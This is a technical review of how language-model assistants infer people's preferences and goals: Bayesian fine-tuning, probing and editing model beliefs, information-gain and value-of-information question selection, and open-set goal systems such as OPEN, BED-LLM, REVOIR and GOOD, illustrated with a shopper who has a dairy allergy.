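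Language models learn more from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses than from the true answers, even though some of the guesses are wrong. The true answer in an early round depends on preferences that the conversation has not yet revealed, so the model cannot work it out, whereas the guess depends only on what the conversation contains. In principle, training on enough true answers should have the same result, since applying Bayes' rule is the best way to predict an uncertain answer. Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they added more examples, so a shortage of data may not fully explain the gap.

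The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task and shares one of its four features, price, so some transfer is unsurprising. The shopping task is more demanding because it uses real products with written descriptions, and a user might want a machine-washable shirt or a bed with a wood frame. Models trained directly on shopping reached 81% to 84%, so the flight training closed much of the gap. The untrained Gemma and Llama models also improved by eight or nine points over the five rounds of shopping, though they had barely improved on flights, so they could apparently learn something from a person's choices in the shopping task.

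The researchers also recruited 500 people to choose flights for themselves. The untrained models did well from the start, probably because they assume people want cheap flights and many do, but they did not improve. The trained models improved and also outperformed the Bayesian Assistant. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that language models handle inconsistent choices better. However, the Assistant gives zero probability to any preferences that would have led to a different choice, which is equivalent to a Boltzmann likelihood with an infinite $\beta$. One careless click can therefore permanently rule out the person's real preferences. With a moderate $\beta$, the click would only make those preferences less probable, and the trained models' advantage might well have disappeared.

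### Reading and replacing a model's beliefs

In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) write that the transfer suggests language models can internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference. But a model could make similar recommendations without using Bayesian inference. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked inside the same models, mainly Gemma 2 9B.

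The Bayesian-trained version's recommendations matched the Bayesian Assistant's 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true answers and about one third, the rate expected by chance, for the untrained model. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained version, as Bayes' rule requires. When the Bayesian-trained version disagreed with the Assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to its third, so many of its errors were near misses.

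Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked for beliefs in the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a language model computes for every token at each layer. They trained linear probes, which compute weighted sums of these numbers, to reproduce the Bayesian Assistant's belief about each feature after four rounds. They measured the error as a divergence that is zero when two distributions match. Treating all five possible weights for a feature as equally likely would give an error of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature. The probes' error was 0.25 on the Bayesian-trained version and 0.40 on the version trained on true answers, but on the untrained model it was little or no better than this baseline. The beliefs became readable in the middle layers.

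A hidden state can contain information that never affects the output, so the researchers also tried replacing the beliefs:

1. For a belief such as "prefers cheap flights", they took the 500 training conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant held it most strongly, and averaged the model's hidden states.
2. In a new conversation, they mixed this average half and half into the model's own hidden states. They did so at the traveller's fourth reply and the 32 tokens after it, across eight layers.
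3. They gave the Bayesian Assistant the same belief and noted whether its recommendation changed.

A model that acts on its beliefs should switch to the Assistant's new choice when the Assistant switches, and otherwise keep its recommendation. The score is the average of the success rates in those two cases, so a model that never switches gets 0.5. The Bayesian-trained version scored 0.77. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. The version trained on true answers scored 0.52 according to the main text and 0.54 in the detailed results.

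This is good evidence that the beliefs in the Bayesian-trained Gemma partly drive its recommendations. It is weaker evidence that the other version's beliefs don't affect its recommendations, because the researchers chose the layers and tokens to suit the Bayesian-trained one. The 500 conversations probably also contained similar choices, so the average may include information about those choices as well as the belief. The effect was smaller in Llama and close to chance in Qwen, even though Bayesian training improved the recommendations of both.

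Feeding the probed beliefs into the Bayesian Assistant's decision rule separates the quality of the beliefs from how well the model uses them. This raised agreement with the Assistant by only 0.02, to 0.86, for the Bayesian-trained version, but by 0.09, to 0.78, for the version trained on true answers. The second version therefore encodes information about the traveller that it doesn't use. Replacing its beliefs with those of the Bayesian-trained version raised its replacement score from 0.52 to 0.61, still well short of 0.77, so better beliefs account for only part of the difference.

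The trained Gemma seems to gather evidence afresh from the whole conversation each time, rather than keep a running belief as a particle method does. Tsvilodub and colleagues restricted which parts of the conversation the model could use at each point. When each recommendation could draw only on the previous reply, agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.56. When the final recommendation could draw on every earlier reply, but earlier recommendations could not, it fell to 0.68. Gathering evidence this way makes the model's belief harder to inspect or correct than a list of weighted goals, where a designer can read the weight on a goal such as "avoids dairy".

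### Where newer models lose accuracy

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between forming a belief and using it in models that had no special training. The study described four types of film viewer to seven open models, then revealed one viewer's ratings one film at a time. The larger models identified the viewer's type better, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of the viewer's rating for another film. All seven models came from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and the largest had 70 billion parameters.

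Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested more recent systems and measured the two kinds of failure separately. Let $p^*$ be the correct probability of some fact, $\hat p$ the probability the model reports, and $L(a, p)$ the expected loss from action $a$ if the probability is $p$. Let $a^*$ be the best action given $p^*$, $a_{\hat p}$ the best action given $\hat p$, and $\hat a$ the action the model takes. Then

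$$\underbrace{L(\hat a, p^*) - L(a^*, p^*)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{L(a_{\hat p}, p^*) - L(a^*, p^*)}_{\text{due to the belief}} + \underbrace{L(\hat a, p^*) - L(a_{\hat p}, p^*)}_{\text{due to the decision}}$$

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.3 that our shopper is allergic to dairy. Buying yoghurt causes a loss of 10 if they are, and leaving it out causes a loss of 1 if they aren't, so the expected losses are 3 and 0.7. An assistant that reports a probability of 0.05 and buys the yoghurt adds 2.3 to the expected loss because its probability is too low. If it reports 0.3 and still buys the yoghurt, the added loss is the same, but the error is in its decision. More evidence about the shopper might help in the first case but would probably do little in the second.

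Sun and colleagues gave models a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome. They asked for the probability of the outcome in a new case and, in a separate prompt, for a decision given stated losses. With at most one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors that increased their loss when they could reason at length before answering. With five features, models like these had some loss, mostly because of their beliefs. That loss may partly overstate their errors, since the prompt did not say how the features determined the outcome, and the loss shrank when the researchers scored the answers against a different rule.

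Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 made decisions that led to large losses even on the easiest problems. It still chose the wrong action in 10% to 13% of cases when the prompt stated the probability. This resembles Gemma's failure to use the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions. In a separate experiment, training models to report accurate beliefs did not necessarily improve their decisions, and training them on decisions improved their decisions but not their beliefs.

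*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasoning made a large difference. In its game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others show it half the time. The player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the biased one. After 15 rounds, the button GPT-5 named had, on average, a 52% probability of being the biased one, according to exact Bayesian inference. Extended reasoning raised this to 80%. Across eight models, reasoning reduced losses from misreading the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but losses from choosing uninformative buttons by only 3.0. Every model was worse than people at choosing buttons. A model that can draw sound conclusions from a shopper's answers may therefore still ask poor questions.

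Current language models can update their beliefs on small, clearly specified problems if they have time to reason, so Gemma's 37% doesn't show that language models can't do this. GOOD's role-play method reads probabilities from the model without such reasoning, so it may miss much of this ability.

### Real choices, with and without Bayes' rule

*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) tested whether explicit updating is still worthwhile, using seven datasets of people's choices among journeys, cars, beers and credit cards. Its system prompts a language model to estimate a person's likely trade-offs, such as how much they would pay to save an hour of travel. It converts the answers into a prior over the weights of a reward function, then updates that prior by Bayes' rule with a Boltzmann likelihood. For comparison, the language model also predicted the person's next choice directly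 from a prompt containing their past choices. Direct prediction was never significantly more accurate than the explicit method and was up to 18 percentage points less accurate.

Before the system had observed any choices, the language model's prior improved accuracy by 5 to 40 points over an uninformative prior, so the model contributed real knowledge. However, its estimates of its own uncertainty were poor. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range for each quantity, they had to widen the ranges about sixteenfold before the system could learn properly from new choices, and they eventually set the width themselves. For choices among options with known features, these results favour using the language model for the prior and a program for the updating.

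### What the flight task leaves out

All 624 simulated travellers care about the same four features, which every flight description lists. A model can do well by learning how much each feature matters, without proposing a goal. A real traveller might choose flights to avoid an airport where they would need a visa, or to arrive before a funeral. The Bayesian Assistant would attribute these choices to some mixture of price, stops and times, and a model that learns to copy its guesses is not rewarded for suggesting the real reason.

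Web shopping comes closer to an open set of goals, because it includes wants like "machine washable" that were not among the flight features. But the test only requires the model to pick a product, so it may often succeed by choosing one that resembles the earlier choices. An assistant that did this for our shopper would recommend more oat milk, and perhaps oat biscuits made with butter. A better test would have the model state why the shopper chose oat milk, then check whether that reason predicts their choices among products without oats.

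## How to choose questions that separate candidate goals

An assistant can try to find out why the shopper bought oat milk by asking questions, but each question takes some of the shopper's time, and many would teach the assistant almost nothing. For example, nearly anyone who had bought two cartons would say yes to "Do you like oat milk?" Before asking a question, the assistant needs to estimate how well the answers would separate its candidate goals.

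### Measuring a question in bits

The standard measure starts from entropy, which expresses the uncertainty of a belief in bits:

$$H(G) = -\sum_g P(g)\,\log_2 P(g)$$

Entropy is zero when one goal has all the belief and one bit when two goals have half each. Suppose the assistant assigns a belief of 0.5 to "wants the healthiest", 0.3 to "is vegan" and 0.2 to "dislikes the taste of milk". For these beliefs, the terms −p log₂ p are 0.500, 0.521 and 0.464, so the entropy is 1.49 bits.

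The expected information gain of a question $q$ is the average drop in entropy that its answers $y$ should bring:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(G) - \sum_y P(y \mid q)\, H(G \mid y, q)$$

Suppose that, of the three kinds of shopper, only the one who wants the healthiest food would answer yes to "Do you buy it for your health?" A yes has probability 0.5 and leaves no uncertainty. A no leaves "is vegan" at 0.6 and "dislikes the taste" at 0.4, with 0.97 bits of entropy. The average remaining entropy is 0.49 bits, so the question reduces entropy by 1 bit on average. "Do you dislike the taste of milk?" reduces it by only 0.72 bits, because the answer will probably be no, which leaves 0.95 bits. The assistant should therefore ask about health first.

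The same quantity has a second form that is often easier to compute:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(Y \mid q) - \sum_g P(g)\, H(Y \mid g, q)$$

A question's value is the uncertainty about its answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the assistant already knew the goal. "Is it raining where you are?" may have even odds of a yes or no, but those odds are the same under every goal, so the two terms cancel and the question's value is zero. Careless answers also reduce a question's value. If the shopper answers wrongly 10% of the time, the health question is worth 0.53 bits instead of 1.

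### A goal that the calculation leaves out

Our shopper has a dairy allergy, and none of the three candidate goals covers it. If the assistant asks "Do you buy it for your health?", the shopper may well say yes. The assistant then assigns all its probability to "wants the healthiest" and records an information gain of 1.49 bits, even though its estimate is now further from the truth.

An open question such as "Why do you buy oat milk?" would probably reveal the allergy. But expected information gain doesn't include that benefit, because it averages only over the answers that people with the three listed goals would give. If people with different goals would give distinct answers, the open question and a multiple-choice question listing the same three reasons both score 1.49 bits. If there is any risk of misreading a free answer, the multiple-choice question scores higher, even though it leaves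 out the allergy.

The measured information gain can even be negative when an answer helps the assistant find the true goal. Suppose a vague answer leads the assistant to add the true goal, "has a dairy allergy", to its list and to give all four goals equal probability. Entropy rises from 1.49 bits to 2, so the measured gain is about minus half a bit.

A designer could add a catch-all candidate, "something else", like the Unspecified Goal in Ma and colleagues' GOOD. If the catch-all has a probability of 0.1, asking whether the reason is one of the three listed would provide 0.47 bits of information on average. This is an improvement, but somebody has to choose the 0.1. The calculation also treats "something else" as a single goal, so it gives no value to finding out which other reason the shopper has.

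### Questions from a prompted model

A language model can ask open questions without this arithmetic. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 to question people about their preferences, an approach they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). They tested it in three domains: which online articles a person would want to read, when they think stealing a loaf of bread is ethical, and which email addresses they think a program should accept as valid.

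GPT-4 had five minutes to ask a participant about their preferences, using yes-or-no questions, open-ended questions, or examples it made up for the participant to judge. Other participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences instead. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 used the transcript or paragraph to predict the probability that the participant would say yes to each one. The experiment had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each method in each domain.

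The score was the increase in the probability GPT-4 gave the participant's actual answer. GATE questions produced a larger increase than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 settings, and in 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs in every setting, although the bread domain had too few participants to establish significance. For articles, GATE did significantly better than asking participants to label real articles from a large collection. Participants generally found the questions less demanding than writing a paragraph.

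Six out of ten is a modest result, but it suggests that questions can reveal things people omit from their own descriptions. In the email domain, participants' paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than they were with no information. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu".

GATE stores no candidate goals or beliefs. In one sense this leaves the set of goals open, since the model can ask about anything. But the method has no way to check whether a question will separate one goal from another, or whether the assistant has enough information.

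### OPEN's calculated comparisons

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, combined a language model with the calculation that GATE lacks. Their system, OPEN, has the model name the features of a weighted sum and put the questions into words, while a Bayesian program tracks the weights and picks the questions:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the domain, such as recommending news articles. It names ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
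2. OPEN creates a collection of "personas", which are particles that each hold a possible weight for every feature. It draws each weight from a normal distribution centred on zero and multiplies it by $1.2 - 0.12i$, where $i$ is the feature's rank.
3. It computes the expected information gain of every comparison between two options with two features each, and picks the highest.
4. GPT-4 turns this comparison into an ordinary question and writes an example article for each option.
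5. The person chooses an option. OPEN weights each persona by how probable it made that choice, fits a normal distribution to the weighted personas and draws new ones from it.

OPEN then returns to the third step. Ten features give 45 possible pairs, and so 990 comparisons between different pairs, which is few enough to check them all. The Boltzmann formula, with two options and a $\beta$ of 1, gives the likelihood of a choice.

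GPT-4's ranking affects only the spread of the prior. The multiplier falls from 1.2 at rank 0 to 0.12 at rank 9. Every distribution is centred on zero, so the prior doesn't favour the person liking science over disliking it. A highly ranked feature starts with more uncertainty, so OPEN will tend to select questions about it early.

A poor ranking could cause lasting errors, though. If the normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1 before the scaling, a weight of 1 on the last feature is more than eight standard deviations from zero. OPEN would therefore have difficulty inferring that someone cares strongly about a feature that GPT-4 ranked last.

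Between 39 and 48 people tested each version of the system. Each person answered questions for five minutes, then saw the headlines and opening lines of 15 pairs of New York Times articles and chose one article from each pair. To predict those choices, GPT-4 scored every article on the ten features and OPEN averaged over its personas. Each version's score was its gain in accuracy since the start of the conversation, added up over time, so a method that learned early scored higher than one that reached the same accuracy late.

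OPEN did best when it both chose the comparisons and made the predictions. The gain was smaller when GPT-4 made the predictions from the same conversations, and also when GPT-4 chose the comparisons and OPEN made the predictions. It was smaller again when participants saw the optimal comparison as a list of feature values instead of an ordinary question worded by GPT-4. One of these participants reported being "thoroughly confused".

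When GPT-4 made the predictions, its open-ended questions far outperformed both kinds of comparison question. OPEN's predictor could not use free-form answers, so the study never tested the most productive questions with the best predictor. OPEN's advantage over open-ended questions comes from better predictions, so it is weak evidence about which questions are best.

One person who answered GPT-4's open-ended questions wrote that the chatbot missed much of what they said, "as though it had its own 'agenda'", and another complained that it kept asking the same question. GPT-4 was working alone in both cases. OPEN recalculates the value of every comparison after each answer, which should make repetition less likely. Participants rated its questions as no more demanding than the others.

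These experiments used a model that is now several generations old. A calculation plausibly still chooses better questions than a prompted model does, since extended reasoning did little to improve the choice of evidence in Guiomar and colleagues' button game.

OPEN can't add features after the first step. If GPT-4 named "price", "organic" and eight other features for our shopper but not "contains dairy", none of the 990 comparisons would mention dairy. Handa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a future version could look for new features when its uncertainty rises. But uncertainty can fall even when the true goal is missing, as it did after the two cartons of oat milk.

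### Products and populations as candidates

A shop can avoid inventing features by treating each product as a candidate goal. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) gave GPT-4 ten products of one type, such as phone cases, and a simulated shopper who wanted one of them. At each turn, GPT-4 wrote eight yes-or-no questions and judged whether each answer was consistent with each product description. The program then asked the question whose answer was expected to leave the least entropy, or uncertainty, about which product the shopper wanted.

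Identifying one product in ten takes $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, so three yes-or-no questions aren't always enough. Over 150 tasks, the method did better after three questions than GPT-4 did after four questions of its own choosing, whether or not GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning. The candidates were limited to the ten products, and a single inconsistent answer removed a product permanently, which works with a simulated shopper who always answers consistently.

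In *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024), Austin, Korikov and colleagues extended the idea to 100 items with a method called PEBOL. PEBOL keeps a separate probability distribution for how much the person would like each restaurant, film or recipe. It picks a promising or uncertain item, and a language model asks about one aspect of it, such as "patriotic themes". Another model then estimates whether each of the 100 descriptions fits the answer. PEBOL doesn't usually choose the question with the highest information gain, because finding a good restaurant doesn't require knowing how much the person dislikes the worst ones.

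The researchers scored each list of ten recommendations as 1 divided by the rank of the item the simulated user wanted, or zero if the item was missing. Random lists would average about 0.03. After ten questions about restaurants, PEBOL averaged 0.27, compared with 0.17 for Gemini Pro and 0.12 for GPT-3.5 without the belief tracking. On recipes, PEBOL's best variant scored only 0.17, compared with 0.16 for Gemini Pro, and another PEBOL variant scored 0.13.

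Much of the advantage on restaurants may come simply from avoiding repeated questions, which may matter as much as the policy for choosing items. When Austin and colleagues withheld the list of aspects the model had already asked about, the restaurant score fell from 0.27 to 0.16.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) and *VISTA* (2026) both derive their candidates from patterns learned from a population, and represent each person as a list of numbers. An answer about one thing then changes the predictions about related things. If people who avoid eggs also tend to avoid milk, an answer about mayonnaise, which contains eggs, helps the assistant predict whether someone avoids milk. A new person can have any combination of numbers, but the criteria or survey questions that define the numbers stay fixed.

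An assistant that identifies only a product or a point in a numerical space also doesn't learn why the user wants it. If it knows only that oat milk is the right product, it can complete this week's task but still won't know whether to buy yoghurt next week.

### Candidates that change with every answer

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, calculate information gain over candidates that a language model writes during the conversation. They tested the method mainly on 20 Questions, in which a player asks yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden animal, celebrity or thing. At each turn:

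1. The model reads the questions and answers so far and writes a varied batch of candidates.
2. It checks each one against every earlier answer. The program drops candidates that make an observed answer too improbable, removes duplicates and gives the rest equal belief. Survivors carry over to the next turn.
3. The model proposes several questions and, for each candidate, gives the probability of each answer.
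4. The program asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

In the paper's illustration, the hidden person is a man born in the twentieth century. Asking "Is he European?" gives 0.80 bits of information, because the question divides the candidates evenly and has a clear answer for each. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal gives 0.01 bits, because the answer, though nearly as uncertain at first, would stay uncertain even if his identity were known.

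Many earlier methods, including the one Piriyakulkij and colleagues used for shopping, assume that a goal fully determines the answer. This removes the second term of the formula, so a question about heavy metal can look almost as good as one about Europe.

The table gives GPT-4o's success rate, in per cent, on 100 targets of each kind. The standard errors are between 2.6 and 5 points.

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
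|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Prompt with written reasoning | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Its own pick from BED-LLM's proposed questions | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Most uncertain answer, ignoring the second term | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| Full method without checking candidates | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| Full method | 93 | 86 | 64 |

Checking candidates against earlier answers mattered most, because GPT-4o regularly proposed candidates that contradicted those answers, and a question that separates impossible candidates wastes a turn. Using a calculation to choose the question also mattered, since GPT-4o did much worse when it chose among the proposed questions by judgement. All six models in the study date from 2024. Newer models would probably do better from a prompt alone, so the gap may be smaller now.

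BED-LLM suits our shopper better than OPEN because its set of candidates can grow, limited only by what the model can generate. But it assigns equal probability to every candidate that survives, so "avoids dairy" and "collects oat-milk cartons" would get the same probability if both fitted the answers. That is reasonable in a game where any animal may be the target. A shopping assistant should use a prior, even though Choudhury and colleagues found that the model's own distribution was heavily overconfident in a few hypotheses.

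BED-LLM was also tested on film preferences, where each candidate was a paragraph about someone's taste. After asking up to five multiple-choice questions, the system recommended ten films to each of 200 simulated viewers, and the model playing the viewer rated them. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from a plain prompt. A version that ignored the second term did no better than the plain prompt, probably because knowing a viewer's taste rarely makes their answer to a question about films certain. The benefit was clearest when different models played the assistant and the viewer, which is encouraging because a real viewer also differs from the assistant's model of them.

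Simulated viewers are an imperfect substitute for people. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play invented characters in their experiments, it imitated participants well on questions about articles and email addresses, but not on questions about stealing bread. Results for film recommendations may therefore carry over to people better than results for moral values would.

### Looking for goals that are not on the list

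BED-LLM can add candidates after each answer, but it doesn't choose questions to find new ones. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by setting aside part of the conversation for discovery. It extends OPEN to investment advice, where the candidates are sets of weights on dimensions such as tolerance for risk. For at least the first two turns, GUIDE only looks for dimensions that matter to the investor. It then asks questions to estimate the weights, while continuing to look for new dimensions in the background.

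Unlike OPEN, GUIDE can also use free-form answers. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, scores each remark against every dimension, so "I love volatility" shifts belief towards a high tolerance for risk. The model also flags any concept that matches no dimension, and GUIDE may add it as a new one. GUIDE stores prohibitions such as "no dairy" as separate rules that disqualify an option, which is better than giving them a heavy weight.

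A new dimension must correspond to measured features of the investments and cover something the existing ones don't. This test doesn't use information gain. It limits how far the set of dimensions can grow. If the data recorded only risk, returns and fees, the model could not represent an investor's objection to weapons manufacturers. Tiwari and colleagues accept the restriction because they think features that a language model invents from a description, as in OPEN, may not predict real decisions. They take their starting dimensions from a survey of investors.

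In simulations, GUIDE made better recommendations than OPEN and PEBOL in the early turns, but mixing kinds of question made it less stable later. The researchers also found that comparing kinds of question by information gain can favour a kind with large predicted gains that seldom materialise. They correct for this by tracking how much recent questions actually reduced uncertainty. Estimates of the value of an open question in a shop would need a similar correction, since the shopper may not give a useful answer.

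Training offers another way to reward discovery. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) treats an exact calculation over all possible goals and answers as intractable, so it trains a model to ask good questions instead. The true goal is known during training, and the reward is based on how much the model's probability for that goal rises after a simulated user answers. An open question that reveals an unexpected goal can therefore earn a high reward, which it could not under a calculation limited to three listed goals. However, the training needs examples with known goals, and if none of them involves an allergy, the model may not learn to ask about one.

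The value of an open question is easier to measure after the answer arrives than to predict. In *GuessingGame* (2025), a language model interprets each answer and updates a belief over concepts, with no list of concepts fixed in advance. But the score rises as the belief narrows to fewer concepts, so an answer that suggests several new concepts may score badly.

A longer list of candidate goals seems to broaden the questions a model asks. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) varied the number of hypotheses available at each step from 3 to 13, and models explored a wider range of topics when they had more. Differences between models persisted, though, and the same model consistently explored the most topics. An assistant's thoroughness may therefore depend on its language model as well as on the length of the list.

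### When an answer would change the purchase

Reducing uncertainty only helps the shopper if it leads to a better basket. In the earlier yoghurt decision, the loss is 10 for buying yoghurt if the shopper is allergic to dairy and 1 for leaving it out if they aren't. If the evidence now supports only a 0.05 chance of an allergy, the assistant should buy the yoghurt if it doesn't ask, for an expected loss of 0.5. It also has no idea whether the shopper prefers strawberry or vanilla, and the wrong flavour causes a loss of 0.2.

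| Question | Information gain | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| "Strawberry or vanilla?" | 1.00 bit | 0.1 |
| "Are you allergic to dairy?" | 0.29 bits | 0.5 |

Expected information gain ranks the flavour question higher, even though the allergy question would avoid five times as much loss. If each question adds a loss of 0.3 for the shopper's time and patience, the assistant should ask about the allergy and guess the flavour.

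The last column is the value of information, the expected improvement in the outcome from having the answer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use it in a system called REVOIR. If the assistant has only one chance to act and acting itself costs nothing, REVOIR asks a question when

$$\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}_{g \mid y}\, R(a,g)\Big] - C \;>\; \max_a \mathbb{E}_g\, R(a,g)$$

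Here $R(a,g)$ is the reward of action $a$ to a person with goal $g$, and $C$ is the penalty for asking and answering. The left-hand side is the expected reward of acting after the answer, minus $C$, and the right-hand side is the expected reward of acting now. A language model writes the candidate goals, so the set can grow. It also keeps or discards old goals at each turn and scores how consistent each goal is with the conversation.

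Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions and on ADAPT, household tasks in which the assistant has to respect a simulated person's preferences. On ADAPT, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model. REVOIR also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked.

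When simulated users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often answered at once instead of asking. Reasoning models without the calculation adapted less well, and they asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. This is worrying for designers who hope that a stronger reasoning model will ask questions when needed.

Other systems from 2026 also choose questions based on how the answers will be used. GUIDE measures uncertainty about how the investments rank for a person, so it ignores differences in weights that would leave the ranking unchanged. VISTA picks survey questions by how much they should reveal about the person's answers to a set of target questions. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal less than a fixed fraction of what the best one was at the start.

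*Value of Information* (2026) describes a simpler system, in which a language model states its belief in each candidate on a given, fixed list. To predict what a question would achieve, the system adds an imagined answer to the conversation and asks the model for new beliefs. BED-LLM tested a related approach, which did considerably worse than having the model predict answers from each candidate. That test used an open set of candidates, though, so the disadvantage may be smaller with a short, fixed list.

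Choosing questions by their value of information does not fix the problem of a goal missing from the candidates. To predict an answer, REVOIR draws a goal from its current candidates and has a language model reply as a person with that goal. If no candidate mentions an allergy, no simulated shopper will have one, and "Is there anything you can't eat?" will have a low estimated value. The real shopper's answer would lead the model to propose the missing goal, but only if the assistant asks. A fixed rule, such as always asking about allergies before buying food for someone new, is safer for dangers that designers can foresee.

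## Assistance games with an open set of goals

Several of the systems that choose questions also let the list of candidate goals grow during a conversation. But in the assistance game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it, the person has a single, fixed reward parameter. In *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) rewrote the game so that the person has a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during the conversation. They also adapted GOOD, their system for inferring goals from dialogue, to play the new game. In the revised version of the paper, retitled *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, GOOD scores goals by having a language model compare candidates in pairs instead of relying on role-play likelihoods.

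### One goal becomes a set

Ma and colleagues start from an ordinary assistance game in which a state either satisfies the person's goal, for a reward of 1, or doesn't, for a reward of 0. They then replace the fixed parameter $\theta$ with a set of goals $G_t$ that can differ at every time step $t$. The rule for how the state changes now also gives the probability of the next set of goals, and the reward counts the goals satisfied:

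$$r(s_t, G_t) = \big|\{\, g \in G_t : s_t \text{ satisfies } g \,\}\big|$$

The idea of an open set of goals comes from open-universe planning problems, where a machine isn't told in advance how many objects exist, such as how many products a shop stocks.

In the paper's example, a shopper begins with "buy cake ingredients", refines this to "vanilla cake for 12", adds "no dairy" after a question, and may later name brands. Once the right items are in the cart, the corresponding goals are removed from the set.

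A shopper with an allergy had the allergy before the question, though, so only the assistant's knowledge changed when "no dairy" came up. The older game can handle this case in principle, because its definition allows $\Theta$ to contain every finite list of sentences. But it can't represent a shopper who wants vanilla, hears about lemon, and then wants lemon. Ma and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people often construct preferences as they go instead of retrieving ones they already have. If so, such changes are common and the new rule is needed. Using the rule then requires a model of how a person's goals respond to what the machine does, which the paper doesn't offer.

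Counting satisfied goals also has odd consequences. Suppose the set contains "vanilla cake for 12" and "no dairy". A cart of ingredients for an ordinary buttery cake scores 1, the same as an empty cart, which satisfies "no dairy". If the shopper adds a favourite brand of vanilla as a goal, the buttery cart can score 2 and rank above the empty one, even for someone with a dairy allergy. An ideal player could also earn more by persuading the shopper to add easy goals, such as candles and napkins. GOOD doesn't compute this reward or plan to maximise it, so these are faults in the formal definition more than in the system.

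### How GOOD keeps its list

Nobody can solve this game exactly when a goal can be any sentence. GOOD approximates a solution by using a language model for each operation, and Ma and colleagues make no claim that it acts optimally or that its beliefs converge. Each of its candidates is a whole list of up to eight goals, such as "vanilla cake for 12, no dairy, nothing too sweet". It begins with only a placeholder, which stands for whatever the other lists leave out. Each round, up to a limit of 30, then goes as follows:

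1. **Act.** A language model reads the transcript and the ranked lists, and picks one or more actions. In the shop, it can search the stock, add or remove an item, talk to the shopper, ask for confirmation, or buy the basket.
2. **Propose.** A model writes a few new lists that mix vague and specific goals. They can include things the person hasn't mentioned but probably wants.
3. **Remove.** GOOD drops lists that now look unlikely, unsafe or repetitive. It cannot merge two lists into one.
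4. **Rank.** If the last action was a conversation, GOOD ranks the remaining lists again.

In an earlier version, the Unspecified Goal triggered the search for new goals, so a false goal that fit fairly well could stop GOOD from looking for others. The current pseudocode avoids this by having the language model propose goals in every round, which requires more calls.

GOOD tells a model which lists are certain and which are not, and the model suggests a topic. Another prompt turns the topic into an open-ended question. GOOD doesn't calculate the value of a question, so it lacks REVOIR's estimate of whether an answer would change the purchase, but it also avoids REVOIR's low estimates for questions about goals that are not yet on the list.

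### A win rate used as a belief

Ma and colleagues tried two ways of ranking the lists. In the simple one, a language model picks the most likely list. The other, which they call probabilistic inference, is a tournament in which GOOD draws 30% of the possible pairs of lists and asks a language model which list in each pair better represents what the person wants, given the transcript. The winner gets two win points and the loser gets two loss points. If the model rates the lists equally likely, each gets one win point, and if it rates them equally unlikely, each gets one loss point.

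GOOD converts the points into a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. With $w$ points for wins and $l$ for losses, the estimated win rate is

$$\frac{w+1}{w+l+2}$$

By default, GOOD treats a list as certain enough to act on when this estimate is at least 0.85 and its variance is at most 0.02. Three wins and no losses are enough, with an estimate of 7/8 (0.875) and a variance of 0.012, but two wins give an estimate of only 0.83. A list with one loss needs eight wins.

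The paper describes the result as a distribution over sets of goals, but it isn't a Bayesian posterior. Suppose the judge always picks the more probable of two lists and GOOD compares every pair once:

| Candidate | Posterior after strong evidence | Posterior after weak evidence | Win rate in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.980 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.015 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

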